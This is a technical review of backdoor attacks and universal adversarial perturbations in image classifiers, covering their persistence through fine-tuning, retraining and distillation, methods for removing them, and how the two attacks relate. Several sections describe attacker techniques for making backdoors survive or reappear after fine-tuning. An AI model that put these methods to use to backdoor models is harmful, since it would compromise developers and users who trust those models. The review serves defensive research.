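The trigger now moves positive images from between 3 and 8 to between −9 and −4, so the classifier still labels them all negative. The first images would escape only after about 183,000 steps, when the weight passes −8. (Decay shrinks the ordinary weights too, but clean images keep pushing them back up.)

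Fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels works much better, but the developer has to know the trigger. The corner pixel is 1 in these images and the loss is large, so training raises the corner weight.

Retraining from scratch on clean data removes the backdoor, because the corner weight starts at a small random value and stays near it. Retraining on the poisoned data brings the backdoor back, because the poisoned images push the weight down again. If the attacker edited the weight by hand and left the data alone, retraining from scratch on the original data also removes the backdoor.

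The old UAP lowers the score by 10 because each of its 10,000 pixel changes has the opposite sign to its corresponding weight, so it does not depend on any single weight. Suppose retraining produces weights of the same size, and 75% of them keep their old sign. Then 7,500 pixels each lower the score by 0.001 and 2,500 each raise it by 0.001, so the total shift is −7.5 + 2.5 = −5, half the original. The UAP now flips only the positive images that scored below 5. If only half the weights kept their sign, the shift would be zero.

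An attacker who can read the new weights can get the full shift back, because the best perturbation with a budget of 0.1 moves the score by 0.1 × Σ|wᵢ| whatever the signs of the weights are.

Real networks have no weight that serves only the trigger, so training on clean images changes some of the weights a backdoor depends on. Only experiments can show how quickly the backdoor fades and how much of a UAP's effect carries over to a network with different weights.

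### Old perturbations on new architectures

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the UAP for each of their six ImageNet networks on the other five. Each row of the table gives one UAP's fooling ratios in percent, at a budget of 10 out of 255.

| UAP made for | On that network | Average on the other five | Highest of the five | Lowest of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7 | 50.4 | 71.8 (CaffeNet) | 42.1 (VGG-16 and VGG-19) |
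| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 49.9 | 74.0 (VGG-F) | 39.9 (VGG-16 and VGG-19) |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 42.9 | 46.2 (VGG-F) | 39.2 (VGG-16) |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 62.4 | 73.1 (VGG-19) | 55.8 (CaffeNet) |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 61.3 | 73.5 (VGG-16) | 53.6 (GoogLeNet) |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 47.1 | 50.5 (GoogLeNet) | 45.5 (VGG-19) |

On average, a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) fooled the network it was computed for on 84% of images and the other networks on 52%. UAPs transferred best between similar architectures, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, and the one computed for GoogLeNet transferred worst. Replacing the architecture therefore weakens an untargeted UAP, but it still works on a large share of images. All six networks were trained on ImageNet, and they probably share some of the directions and features that make UAPs possible.

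Other ways of making the perturbation can improve transfer. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017), a second network generates the UAP. One made for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 caused a 61.2% error rate on ResNet-101, 5.4 points lower than on VGG-19. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) describes an attack that also distorts the image's geometry slightly. It reports that a version made for GoogLeNet fooled each of the other networks tested on more than 82% of images. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes UAPs that still work after the image is rotated, shifted or rescaled. It finds that they transfer between convolutional networks but less well to or from a vision transformer.

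An attacker's control over which label the classifier gives transfers much less well than the ability to cause errors. In their 2020 paper on images and perturbations, Zhang and colleagues took a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) made to get the label "sea lion" from VGG-16 and tried it on other networks. It changed 37% of ResNet-152's labels, but only 0.01% of images became "sea lion", compared with 83% on VGG-16. Even on VGG-19, which differs from VGG-16 by only three layers, it changed 83% of labels but produced "sea lion" on only 14% of images. Between networks from different families, no perturbation produced its target label more than 1.7% of the time. An attacker who needs a particular label therefore has to make a new perturbation when the victim changes architecture, although the old one may still cause errors.

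None of these experiments tested whether a perturbation still worked after the same architecture was retrained on the same data. The closest substitute is the transfer rate between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which is about 73%.

### Old perturbations after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model keeps much of what the original model learned, including its weaknesses. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, made a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) for a network trained on ImageNet and used it against versions of that network that they had fine-tuned to recognise pets, flowers, cars and other things. The UAP clearly reduced the fine-tuned networks' accuracy but had almost no effect on networks trained from scratch for the same tasks.

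In this test, the old universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) survives clean fine-tuning but not retraining from scratch on different data. This suggests that transfer between ImageNet networks depends a lot on their shared training data.

The same researchers made UAPs for a network they had fine-tuned to recognise letters, then applied them to earlier versions of the network saved during fine-tuning. The attack had a very high success rate even on the earliest version. If fine-tuning had created the weakness, the success rate would have risen as training went on, so the weakness most likely existed before fine-tuning.

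Inheriting ImageNet weights also made networks easier to fool with ordinary adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a network trained from scratch and one fine-tuned from ImageNet both classified about 95% of clean images correctly. Under an attack with a perturbation budget of only 0.5, accuracy fell to 57% for the network trained from scratch and to 1% for the fine-tuned one. The perturbations were newly made for each network, so they show a general weakness rather than the survival of a particular pattern.

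Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried fine-tuning on attacked inputs. They computed ten UAPs for VGG-F, added one at random to about half the training images, and trained the network for five more epochs (passes through the training set). A new UAP computed for the fine-tuned network fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before fine-tuning. When they repeated the procedure, the figure rose to 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%.

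This result concerns repeating the attack. It does not show how well the ten old perturbations worked afterwards, and they may have worked much less well. It is still bad news for a developer whose opponent can read the weights, because the opponent can make a new perturbation.

### How quickly does clean fine-tuning erase a backdoor?

BadNets tested whether a backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier persists when the network is adapted to a new task. The attacker trained a network on American signs with a backdoor that produced random wrong labels, which cut its accuracy to 1.3% on images containing the trigger. A user then adapted this network to Swedish signs, keeping the convolutional layers and retraining only the last three layers on clean images.

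The Swedish network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. A network trained without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. Some of the backdoor's effect therefore survived, but most of it did not, even though the user had left the early layers unchanged.

An attacker can prepare for this loss. Some neurons in the American network responded only to the trigger. When the attacker multiplied those neurons' input weights by 20 before releasing the network, the Swedish version's accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean signs.

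Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared how three kinds of backdoor withstand fine-tuning. The attacker released a network for classifying German traffic signs, and the user fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of Belgian signs. The backdoor made by editing weights by hand disappeared after one epoch, while the BadNets backdoor faded slowly. The architectural backdoor, which uses a fixed formula to detect a small checkerboard, did not weaken, although the wrong label it produced sometimes changed during training.

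Whether a backdoor survives also depends on its trigger. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoored ResNet-50 networks on clean ImageNet photographs, using 1% of the data.

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 99.1% | 0.7% | 76.5% | 52.5% |
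| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.2% | 68.1% |
| Refool | Faint reflection | 97.7% | 92.3% | 75.7% | 66.8% |
| Blend | Second picture blended in | 99.9% | 99.9% | 76.0% | 68.4% |

Fine-tuning erased two backdoors and left two almost intact. The BadNets result is less impressive because the network also lost 24 points of clean accuracy, so fine-tuning must have changed it a great deal. WaNet and Blend are a fairer comparison because both networks lost about eight points. One of these backdoors disappeared, while the other did not weaken at all. Both triggers cover the whole image, so trigger size alone cannot explain the difference.

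*Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason why fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor. A well-trained model already has a very low loss on clean images, so the gradients are small, and further training hardly changes the weights and leaves the backdoor in place. This explanation fits the networks that keep their backdoors, but it does not predict which ones will lose them.

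### Learning one task after another

Some systems keep learning new tasks after release, and each task changes the weights. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, planted backdoors during the first task and trained the network on the other four.

One test image was a photograph of a dog with a trigger. By the third task, a network backdoored with BadNets relied on the dog's face instead of the trigger and labelled the image correctly again. On the same image, a clean-label backdoor failed at the second task, and one with a changing trigger failed at the fourth. Averaged across all five tasks, however, these three backdoors succeeded 73% to 75% of the time under one training method, so later training weakened them but did not remove them at once.

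Guo and colleagues then compared how much the weights changed in 200 neurons that were important for the first task and 200 chosen at random. Over the later tasks, the weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, and those of the random ones by 0.36. Different tasks used mostly different neurons, with an overlap of at most 6.4%, so learning the later tasks required little change to the neurons that the first task needed.

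They used this to build a more persistent backdoor. An attacker who controls the training of just one task places the backdoor in the neurons important to that task. Across six training methods, two networks and three datasets, the backdoor succeeded about 90% of the time on average, and 82% in the worst case. When they put the backdoor in random neurons instead, it began to fail at the second task.

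These stable neurons are a real network's closest equivalent to the corner weight in the linear example, since training on later data mostly doesn't change them. The training methods probably help the attacker too. Several penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, so that the model does not forget what it has learned, and this can also protect a backdoor.

### Backdoors that appear after fine-tuning

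An attacker can also design a backdoor that fine-tuning activates. Earlier attacks of this kind were designed for users who would leave part of the network unchanged or train it on a similar task. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) notes that one such attack's success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the user fine-tuned every layer.

One backdoor attack is meant to survive fine-tuning. The attacker collects some data resembling the user's, fine-tunes several copies of the network on it, and looks for a trigger that works on those copies but not on the original. The attacker trains the network on the expected task and the backdoor together, then trains it to ignore the trigger and releases it. The backdoor returns when the user fine-tunes the network on clean data. On average, the attack success rate rose by 57 percentage points between release and the end of fine-tuning,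 and it reached 97% in the best case.

In one test, the attacker prepared the network with one collection of aerial photographs and the user fine-tuned it on another. The trigger then made the network label 87% of images of other scenes as "parking lot", compared with 18% for the best earlier attack of the same kind. The advantage was much smaller on microscope images of tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data. There the rates were 72% and 63%, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

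The attacker has to guess the user's task well enough to collect similar images, and Jin and colleagues do not claim that the attack carries over to unrelated tasks. Still, the attack makes the usual advice to fine-tune a downloaded model look risky. A user who tests the model before fine-tuning may not find the backdoor, and clean fine-tuning revived the backdoor after some defences seemed to have removed it.

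### Removing a backdoor on purpose

If a developer knows the trigger, fine-tuning on attacked inputs is the obvious remedy. A method called Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct an unknown trigger, then trains the model on images that carry it, with correct labels. Zhu and colleagues tested this and scored the result by "fidelity":

(clean accuracy after − attack success rate after) / clean accuracy before.

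Zhu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse using a score on which a perfect repair gets 100%. On German traffic signs, it scored 96% or more on all four networks against both attacks. On handwritten digits with a reflection as the trigger, it scored 73% on one network, 15% on another and below zero on the other two, which means the backdoor's success rate was higher than the classifier's accuracy. They attribute the poor results on digits to the size of the trigger, since a reflection can be as large as the whole image and is hard to reconstruct.

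SEAM does not need the trigger to remove a backdoor. It first trains the model briefly on a few clean images with random wrong labels, which makes the model forget almost everything. It then retrains the model on clean images with correct labels. The model relearns its normal task, but the clean data contains no examples from which it could relearn the backdoor.

To remove backdoors, SEAM used 0.1% of the training data for forgetting and 10% for relearning. In 24 tests on digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from about 100% to at most 3.7%. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a reflection trigger, it fell to 2.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 92.1%. On CIFAR-10 with another trigger and the same amount of clean data, ordinary fine-tuning of the last two layers scored 44% for fidelity, compared with 96% for SEAM.

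SEAM was also faster than retraining. It reached 91.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about 12 minutes, while training the network from scratch took about three hours and reached 92.2%. Training from scratch with only a tenth of the data gave 71.8%. SEAM's forgetting step mostly changes the layers near the output, so the model can reuse its early layers when it relearns the task.

SEAM would not work on the linear classifier. Wrong labels make the loss large, but the corner pixel is still 0 in every clean image, so its weight would stay at −20. SEAM depends on the backdoor sharing weights with the normal task. The backdoors in these tests evidently did, but an attacker who could keep the two sets of weights separate might defeat it. For the same reason, SEAM should have no effect on an architectural backdoor whose detector has no adjustable weights.

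### Starting again from random weights

Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives retraining. The attacker used each of the three routes to backdoor a network on CIFAR-10. The defender then discarded the weights and trained the same architecture from scratch to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. The researchers repeated this 50 times for each route.

Afterwards, the trigger had no more effect on the networks backdoored with poisoned data or edited weights than on one that had never been backdoored. The architectural backdoor still reduced accuracy to chance. One network classified everyone as "Will Smith" when the checkerboard was present.

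The defender in this test had new, clean data. Retraining on the poisoned dataset would plant the BadNets backdoor again, and switching to a different architecture would probably not prevent this. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, BadNets succeeded about 99% of the time on both ResNet-50 and ResNet-18.

An architectural backdoor survives training only if the network cannot learn to cancel it. When a trigger detector also responded to some clean images, it caused errors during training, and the network could learn to subtract its signal. The attacker therefore needs a detector that does not respond to clean images, and a path from the input to the output with no adjustable weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also used a program to search for backdoored architectures. Almost all the backdoors it found disappeared within a few epochs of fine-tuning.

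Defenders can look for signs of these requirements. A developer can reject any design that connects the input directly to a late layer, or check for parts of the network whose output hardly ever changes. Rebuilding the network from a trusted design removes the backdoor completely.

### Copying an old model into a new one

Developers sometimes replace a large network with a smaller one by distillation. They run images through the old network, the teacher, and train the new one, the student, to give the same outputs. The student does not use the teacher's weights and can have any architecture.

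Lee and colleagues distilled backdoored ResNet-50 networks into ResNet-18 students, using clean ImageNet photographs. The attack success rate fell from 99.1% in the teacher to 0.1% in the student for BadNets, and from 99.9% to 0.1% for Blend, which had fully survived fine-tuning. None of the photographs contained a trigger, so the student was never trained to copy the teacher's response to one.

They then designed a backdoor that does pass from teacher to student. The attacker searches the clean images for a pattern that many of them already share, such as a small patch in the bottom right corner or broad variations in brightness, and uses it as the trigger. The attacker changes only the labels of the images that contain it. The student is trained on clean photographs that contain the same pattern, so it learns to copy the teacher's wrong answers. To get another image misclassified, the attacker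 adds the pattern to it.

The two versions of this backdoor succeeded 96% to 97% of the time in the ResNet-18 student, and 88% and 96% of the time in a small vision transformer. But the attack depends on the images the developer uses. When Lee and colleagues left the attacker's target class out of a smaller set of photographs, the success rate in the student was zero.

The backdoor also has drawbacks for the attacker. The teachers' clean accuracy was two to four points below normal, which a careful buyer might notice. If the trigger pattern occurs in clean images, training on correctly labeled data can also weaken the backdoor. After clean fine-tuning, the patch version's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 35% on ResNet-50 and 22% on ResNet-18. The brightness version kept 99.8% on ResNet-50 but only 3% on ResNet-18, so the pattern's presence in clean data also does not determine whether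 the backdoor survives.

### Permanent or temporary?

Wu and Zhang's term "permanent" is accurate for a backdoor in a model that nobody changes, and for an architectural backdoor as long as the design stays in use. But it doesn't describe backdoors in general, since one epoch of clean fine-tuning removed some of them. "Temporary" understates how long a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) can last, because it can remain effective after fine-tuning and partly effective after a change of architecture.

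If an attack fails on the new model, an attacker with access to that model can make another UAP, often in under an hour. A backdoor attacker has to wait for another chance to tamper with the data, code or weights, unless the old poisoned data is still in the training set.

In the table, "old UAP" means a perturbation made for the model before the change.

| Change to the model | Old UAP | Backdoor from poisoned data | Backdoor from edited weights | Architectural backdoor |
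|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | Still reduces accuracy | Anything from no loss to complete loss | Gone after one epoch in the one test | Survives |
| Fine-tuning on attacked inputs | Not measured; a new UAP fooled 76% instead of 94% | Mostly removed if the developer can reconstruct the trigger | Not tested | Not tested |
| Retraining on the same data | Not tested; about 73% between VGG-16 and VGG-19 | Returns | Gone | Survives |
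| Retraining on clean data | Almost no effect when the new data are for another task | Gone | Gone | Survives |
| New architecture, same data | Fools 52% on average; rarely gives the chosen label | Returns | Gone | Gone |
| New architecture, distilled on clean images | Not tested | Gone, unless clean images contain the trigger pattern | Not tested | Gone, unless clean images set it off |

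## Is a backdoor a universal perturbation that someone planted?

A backdoor trigger and a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) can look the same to the owner of a finished model. But an attacker trained the model to respond to the trigger, whereas ordinary training left it vulnerable to the UAP. Some researchers consider this difference minor and study the two as one kind of attack. Others think it changes what an attacker can do.

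### One formula for both

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, wrote adversarial examples, poisoned models and backdoors as a single optimisation problem, in which the attacker may change the image, the weights or both. Write x₀ for a clean image, x for the altered image, θ for the altered weights and t for the label the attacker wants. The attacker looks for

min over θ of the average over x₀ in T of [ min over x of L( f(x; θ), t ) ],

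where T is the set of images under attack. There are two limits. Each altered image must stay within a distance ε of the original, and the altered model's predictions on other images may differ from the normal model's by at most δ on average. Different settings give different attacks:

- With δ = 0 and one image in T, the attacker can change only that image, and the result is an adversarial example.
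- With ε = 0, the attacker can change only the weights, and the result is a poisoned model that misclassifies unaltered images.
- If the change x − x₀ and the label t must be the same for every image, the result is a backdoor, and the shared change is its trigger.

Pang and colleagues do not list UAPs separately, but adding the constraint δ = 0 to the backdoor setting gives a targeted UAP. In this formula, a backdoor is a targeted UAP made by an attacker who can also change the weights.

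The formula combines much the same three goals as Wu and colleagues' formula, under the names efficacy (the model gives the attacker's label), fidelity (the altered image still resembles the original) and specificity (the attack leaves other images alone). No attacker can fully achieve all three, because the model's answer stays the same unless the image or the model changes. An adversarial example reduces only fidelity, a poisoned model reduces only specificity, and a backdoor can reduce both.

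### Paying a little of both costs

Pang and colleagues then built an attack that changes both the image and the weights. It adjusts the image while the weights stay fixed, retrains the weights on normal data mixed with copies of the altered image, and repeats, usually for fewer than 20 rounds. They tested it on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs, photographs of skin lesions and a 20-class version of ImageNet, attacking 1,000 randomly chosen images from each.

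The change to the image and the side effects on other images are both measured relative to an attack of only one kind that achieves the same result. On the traffic signs, changing the image by 5% of what an adversarial example needs cut the side effects almost in half. Conversely, on CIFAR-10, accepting a tenth of the side effects of poisoning reduced the necessary change to the image by 37%.

In the skin-lesion results, combining the two attacks was much more effective than using either alone. An adversarial example limited to a fifth of the usual change to the image gave the attacker's label a probability of about 0.25. Poisoning limited to a fifth of the usual side effects raised the probability to about 0.4. Using both attacks within the same limits raised it to more than 0.8.

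The paper offers a geometric explanation. To misclassify an unaltered image, the model's decision boundary has to bulge far enough to include it, and any other images inside the bulge also change label. If the attacker moves the image partway towards the boundary, the bulge can be shorter. In many dimensions, the volume of a bulge shrinks much faster than its height. The paper's approximation implies that in 100 dimensions, making a low bulge 5% shorter removes over 90% of its volume. The measured reductions were far smaller, even though images have thousands of dimensions, so the explanation probably gets the direction of the effect right but not its size.

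The attacker can also choose the mixture to suit the detectors in use. On ImageNet, when the change to the image rose from zero to 35% of the usual amount, one input detector caught 53% of attacks instead of 17%, while a detector that inspects the model caught 44% instead of 63%.

The joint attack also resisted adversarial retraining, a defence that continues training on adversarial examples with correct labels. On the skin lesions, ordinary adversarial examples succeeded less than 40% of the time after retraining, while the joint attack succeeded nearly 80% of the time and changed the image much less. The change was 30 times smaller according to the paper's table, but two orders of magnitude smaller according to its text. It was 15 times smaller on CIFAR-10 and four times smaller on ImageNet, with no difference on the traffic signs.

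These experiments attacked one image at a time, so they compare adversarial examples with targeted poisoning, not UAPs with backdoors. They are good evidence that changes to images and weights can substitute for each other. The formula is weaker evidence that the attacks are the same, because two patterns can satisfy the same formula and still work for different reasons.

### Backdoors in models that nobody tampered with

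If a backdoor is just a planted UAP, models that nobody has tampered with should also contain patterns that work like triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) searched for such patterns in 56 models downloaded from the internet, of which 40 were image classifiers, 14 processed text and two analysed software.

One study looked for triggers of the same forms as those in 20 published backdoor attacks, such as patches, blended pictures and colour filters. The search is much like making a targeted universal adversarial perturbation. It keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pattern until most images get the chosen label. A penalty keeps the pattern no larger than the trigger in the published attack.

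They found 315 of these "natural backdoors", with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the image made an ordinary VGG-16 network assign the chosen label to 93.8% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The planted patch they compared it with covered 4.6% of the image. For a film-review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the predicted label on 90% of test reviews.

The table gives average success rates for 20 normally trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, using the most effective target label found for each one.

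| Form of the natural trigger | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Half of another picture | 99.95% |
| Sunrise colouring | 89.8% |
| Small patch | 88.3% |
| Blended pattern | 86.4% |
| Reflection | 79.7% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% |
| Slight warping | 31.5% |

The result for half a picture means little, because replacing that much of an image would be expected to change its label. The result for warping is more interesting, because attackers can plant warping triggers that work almost every time, but the search found no good natural equivalent. Tao and colleagues suggest this is because such small twists do not occur in the real world.

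Researchers have traced natural backdoors mainly to the training data. When they made triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks, most also succeeded more than 70% of the time on five other networks trained on the same data.

"Natural backdoor" is largely a new name for existing attacks. A natural patch backdoor is an adversarial patch, and a faint natural backdoor with a chosen label is a targeted UAP. Tao and colleagues say that UAPs are a narrower category because they allow only small pixel changes and have no target label, but targeted UAPs do have one. Their definition of a backdoor requires an accurate model and a single transformation that moves most images to a chosen label without changing what people see in them. They deliberately don't require that anyone planted the weakness, so a sufficiently reliable targeted UAP is a backdoor under this definition.

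Trigger-like patterns can also arise when a developer tries to make a network safer. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) studies a failure in which a network overfits to the adversarial examples used to train it. The perturbations computed for these networks contained trigger-like features, though nobody had planted any. The paper argues that this failure and ordinary backdoors are both cases of a network overfitting to a trigger.

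### Telling a planted trigger from a natural feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that even the training data may not reveal whether someone planted a trigger. Statistical methods for finding tampered examples depend on knowing something about the clean data, for instance that they roughly follow a bell curve, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs. If many of the cats in a dataset wear hats, an attacker may have added the hats, or they may have been in the original photographs. The images and labels could be identical in both cases.

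Any method for finding poisoned examples therefore has to assume something about the data or the attack, and an attacker can try to violate that assumption. Some methods assume that a network represents poisoned and clean images differently, but an attacker can make the representations overlap. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be as large as a hat. Still others assume that poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones, but poisoned examples with correct labels can help.

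The distinction is even less clear when the attacker leaves every image unchanged. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors* (2025) looks for a trigger that resembles variation already present in the images, and plants it by changing only the labels. The attack can work with 0.1% of the data poisoned.

But a planted trigger and a natural feature can differ even when no one can tell them apart from the dataset alone. Someone with a trusted earlier copy of the dataset could find added hats by comparing files, and a model trained on that copy would not have learned the attacker's rule about hats. The argument also concerns features that the training data connect to a label. Park and colleagues trained a network on UAPs and found that they contain few such features. The argument therefore links backdoors more closely to natural triggers, such as tennis balls and deer antlers,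 than to UAPs.

### UAPs as triggers

Some attackers avoid the choice by planting a UAP. In *Silent Killer*, Lederer, Maimon and Rokach (2023) computed a UAP on their own network, with a budget of 16 out of 255, to move images from one class to another. They then used it as the trigger in a clean-label attack that poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. When the victim's network shared their network's architecture, the attack success rate was 82% to 96%, depending on the architecture. The rate rose to between 91% and 99% when they adjusted the poisoned images so that training on them would also lower the attacker's loss.

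In another test, Lederer and colleagues used the same poisoning method with two kinds of 8 × 8 patch. A patch optimised like a UAP succeeded 78% of the time on average, compared with 33% for an arbitrary colourful one. This gives an attacker who cannot change labels good reason to use a UAP as the trigger. But using one makes the results harder to interpret, because a UAP may fool the victim's network without any poisoning.

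*UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where that is much less likely. Han and colleagues computed UAPs on image classifiers and planted them in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. A diffusion model does not assign labels, so the UAP has no label to change. The attacker has to train the model to generate a chosen picture when the initial noise contains the pattern. Han and colleagues chose UAPs because they are faint, work with any image and are hard for defenders to reconstruct.

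### What planting adds

Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, call a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) a "ghost" backdoor, one that exists even in a clean model. They say that a backdoor trigger can be any pattern, while a UAP depends on the model, and that backdoors usually succeed much more often, especially when the attacker wants the model to output a particular label.

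The difference in success rates is a matter of degree, since making a UAP slightly stronger can close much of the gap. A more fundamental difference is that a backdoor attacker is free to choose the pattern, whereas an attacker who wants a UAP to produce a chosen label normally has to compute the pattern on the target network or a similar one. *Checkerboard* (2026) gives an extreme example of this freedom, in which the attacker writes the trigger from a formula, without using any data or training a model. The attack works even though every poisoned image keeps its correct label.

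Tao and colleagues' results do not contradict this, because the team found effective patches by searching clean models and had to accept whatever patterns the search produced. A planted trigger can also be much smaller. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's backdoor needed only one pixel, while Tao and colleagues' VGG-16 patch changed about 480.

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, found that a network's response to a planted trigger can depend closely on the trigger's position and appearance. They planted a 3 × 3 black and grey square in the corner of CIFAR-10 images. Moving the square by two or three pixels at inference cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also weakened the attack, but brightening them did not. This sensitivity suggests that the network had learned a narrow rule about that particular square. It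 is not a basic difference between the two kinds of attack, because a backdoor attacker can avoid it by varying the trigger's position in the poisoned images, much as designers of adversarial patches vary the position of theirs.

Other triggers are not small, fixed changes. A film director's name in a review is a normal part of the text, and a warping trigger moves pixels by amounts that depend on the image. These triggers are universal perturbations only if the term covers any consistent change to the input, or even a feature that nobody added.

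### Trying the trigger on a clean model

A more direct way to separate the two attacks is to add the trigger to images and give them to a model that nobody has backdoored. *BackWeak* turns this into a formal test. Let G(x) be the image x with the trigger added, k the predictions of a clean model and p₀ the share of ordinary images that this model already gives the target label t. The trigger is "weak" if

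Pr[ k(G(x)) = t ] ≤ p₀ + 0.1.

A weak trigger has little effect until someone plants a backdoor. A strong targeted UAP fails the test by design.

The paper applied it to attacks meant to survive distillation from a teacher network to a student. One of these, ADBA, optimises its trigger to produce the target label. ADBA's code was not public, so the researchers had to rebuild it. The table compares it with their own attack, whose trigger they deliberately kept weak. The success rates are for the teachers.

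| Attack | Dataset | Trigger on a clean model | Trigger on the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 97.6% |
| ADBA | ImageNet, 50 classes | 1.2% | 90.1% |
| *BackWeak* | CIFAR-10 | 4.9% | 99.97% |
| *BackWeak* | ImageNet, 50 classes | 5.8% | 99.9% |

On CIFAR-10, planting the ADBA backdoor raised the attack's success rate by only three percentage points. For students trained by the most common distillation method, it made the attack slightly less successful. The trigger fooled clean students 95% to 96% of the time and backdoored ones 92% to 96%. The attacker could have used the pattern as a UAP without planting the backdoor.

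ADBA's 90% success rate on ImageNet is weaker evidence of a backdoor than it first appears. The teacher's clean accuracy had fallen from 74% to 27%, and adding the trigger raised the share of images given the target label by only 18 points. This implies that the damaged model was already giving that label to roughly 70% of clean images, so most of the success rate did not depend on the trigger.

A second published attack, SCAR, is supposed to do nothing in the teacher and become active in the student. The researchers tested a simplified version on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 32 out of 255, the trigger succeeded on 84% to 88% of images in the students, but it also raised the target label's share by 90 points on a clean teacher. With a budget of 8, it raised that share by only 14 points and succeeded less than 5% of the time in the students. They conclude that SCAR trains the teacher to ignore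 a UAP but the student does not learn to do so. Their version left out the optimisation step that takes the most compute, so the full attack may do more.

*BackWeak*'s own attack shows that a trigger's effect can also come almost entirely from planting. Its trigger barely affected clean models but almost always worked after planting, and the teacher's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 90.6% to 88.0%. A plain white 5 × 5 patch also passed the test, raising the target label's share by 0.6 points on a clean model and succeeding 98.5% of the time on a backdoored one. The attacker did, however, poison a large share of the training images (30%).

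Classic triggers also need a planted backdoor to work. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested four on clean networks: the BadNets patch, a blended picture, slight warping and a pattern that varies with the image. On CIFAR-10, each produced the target label about 10% of the time, no better than chance. Once the backdoors were planted, success rates on a ResNet-18 ranged from 60% for warping to 97% for the patch.

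### What planting does inside the network

Abad and colleagues also recorded the network's internal summary of each image with and without the trigger, and took the difference between the two sets' averages to get a "backdoor direction". They then moved the summaries of clean images along this direction, without changing the images. In a network backdoored with BadNets, the average probability of the target label rose from 7% to about 90% when the summaries moved 60% of the usual distance, and to nearly 100% when they moved the full distance.

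A backdoored network has a single direction that leads many different images to the same label. Shared directions also help explain why universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs) exist, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured them in pixel space, from images to decision boundaries, not inside the network. The main difference is that a backdoor attacker creates such a direction instead of having to find an existing one, as a UAP attacker does.

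Patterns other than the trigger can use the new direction. Abad and colleagues computed perturbations that both produced the target label and moved the network's summary along the backdoor direction. With a budget of 32 out of 255, these succeeded on 92% to 100% of images in the CIFAR-10 tests. The success rate alone is weak evidence that the perturbations used the backdoor, because a targeted adversarial example can often reach a chosen label without one. Their alignment with the backdoor direction is better evidence. The perturbations were made separately for each image, so they were not UAPs.

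The linear classifier shows how planting a backdoor can make UAPs stronger. With a budget of 0.1 per pixel, the best UAP for the clean classifier lowers the score by 10. After the attacker plants a weight of −20 on the corner pixel, the same budget can lower the score by 12, because raising that pixel by 0.1 lowers it by another 2. *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect in deep networks. UAPs for backdoored models needed smaller changes than UAPs for clean ones, and the paper used this difference to detect backdoors.

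Untargeted adversarial examples made for single images do not show this preference. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor's target was among the labels that these examples reached least often. This is probably because an untargeted attack on one image crosses the nearest decision boundary, and for most images the backdoor is not the shortest route to an error. A UAP has to work on many images at once, so a route that they all share is more useful.

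### How far the identity holds

A backdoor with a small, fixed trigger can largely be considered a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) that someone planted, but only for the altered model. The trigger changes that model's prediction on most images and stays within a perturbation budget, so it meets the formal condition for a UAP. Someone who has only the finished model cannot tell from the trigger's success rate whether anyone planted the response.

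A backdoor usually differs from a universal perturbation because most planted triggers do nothing to a clean network, so the attacker has created a new weakness instead of finding an existing one. This is also why the attacker can choose an arbitrary pattern or a single pixel as the trigger. The two also differ when the trigger is a name or an object that already occurs in ordinary inputs, because then there may be no perturbation.

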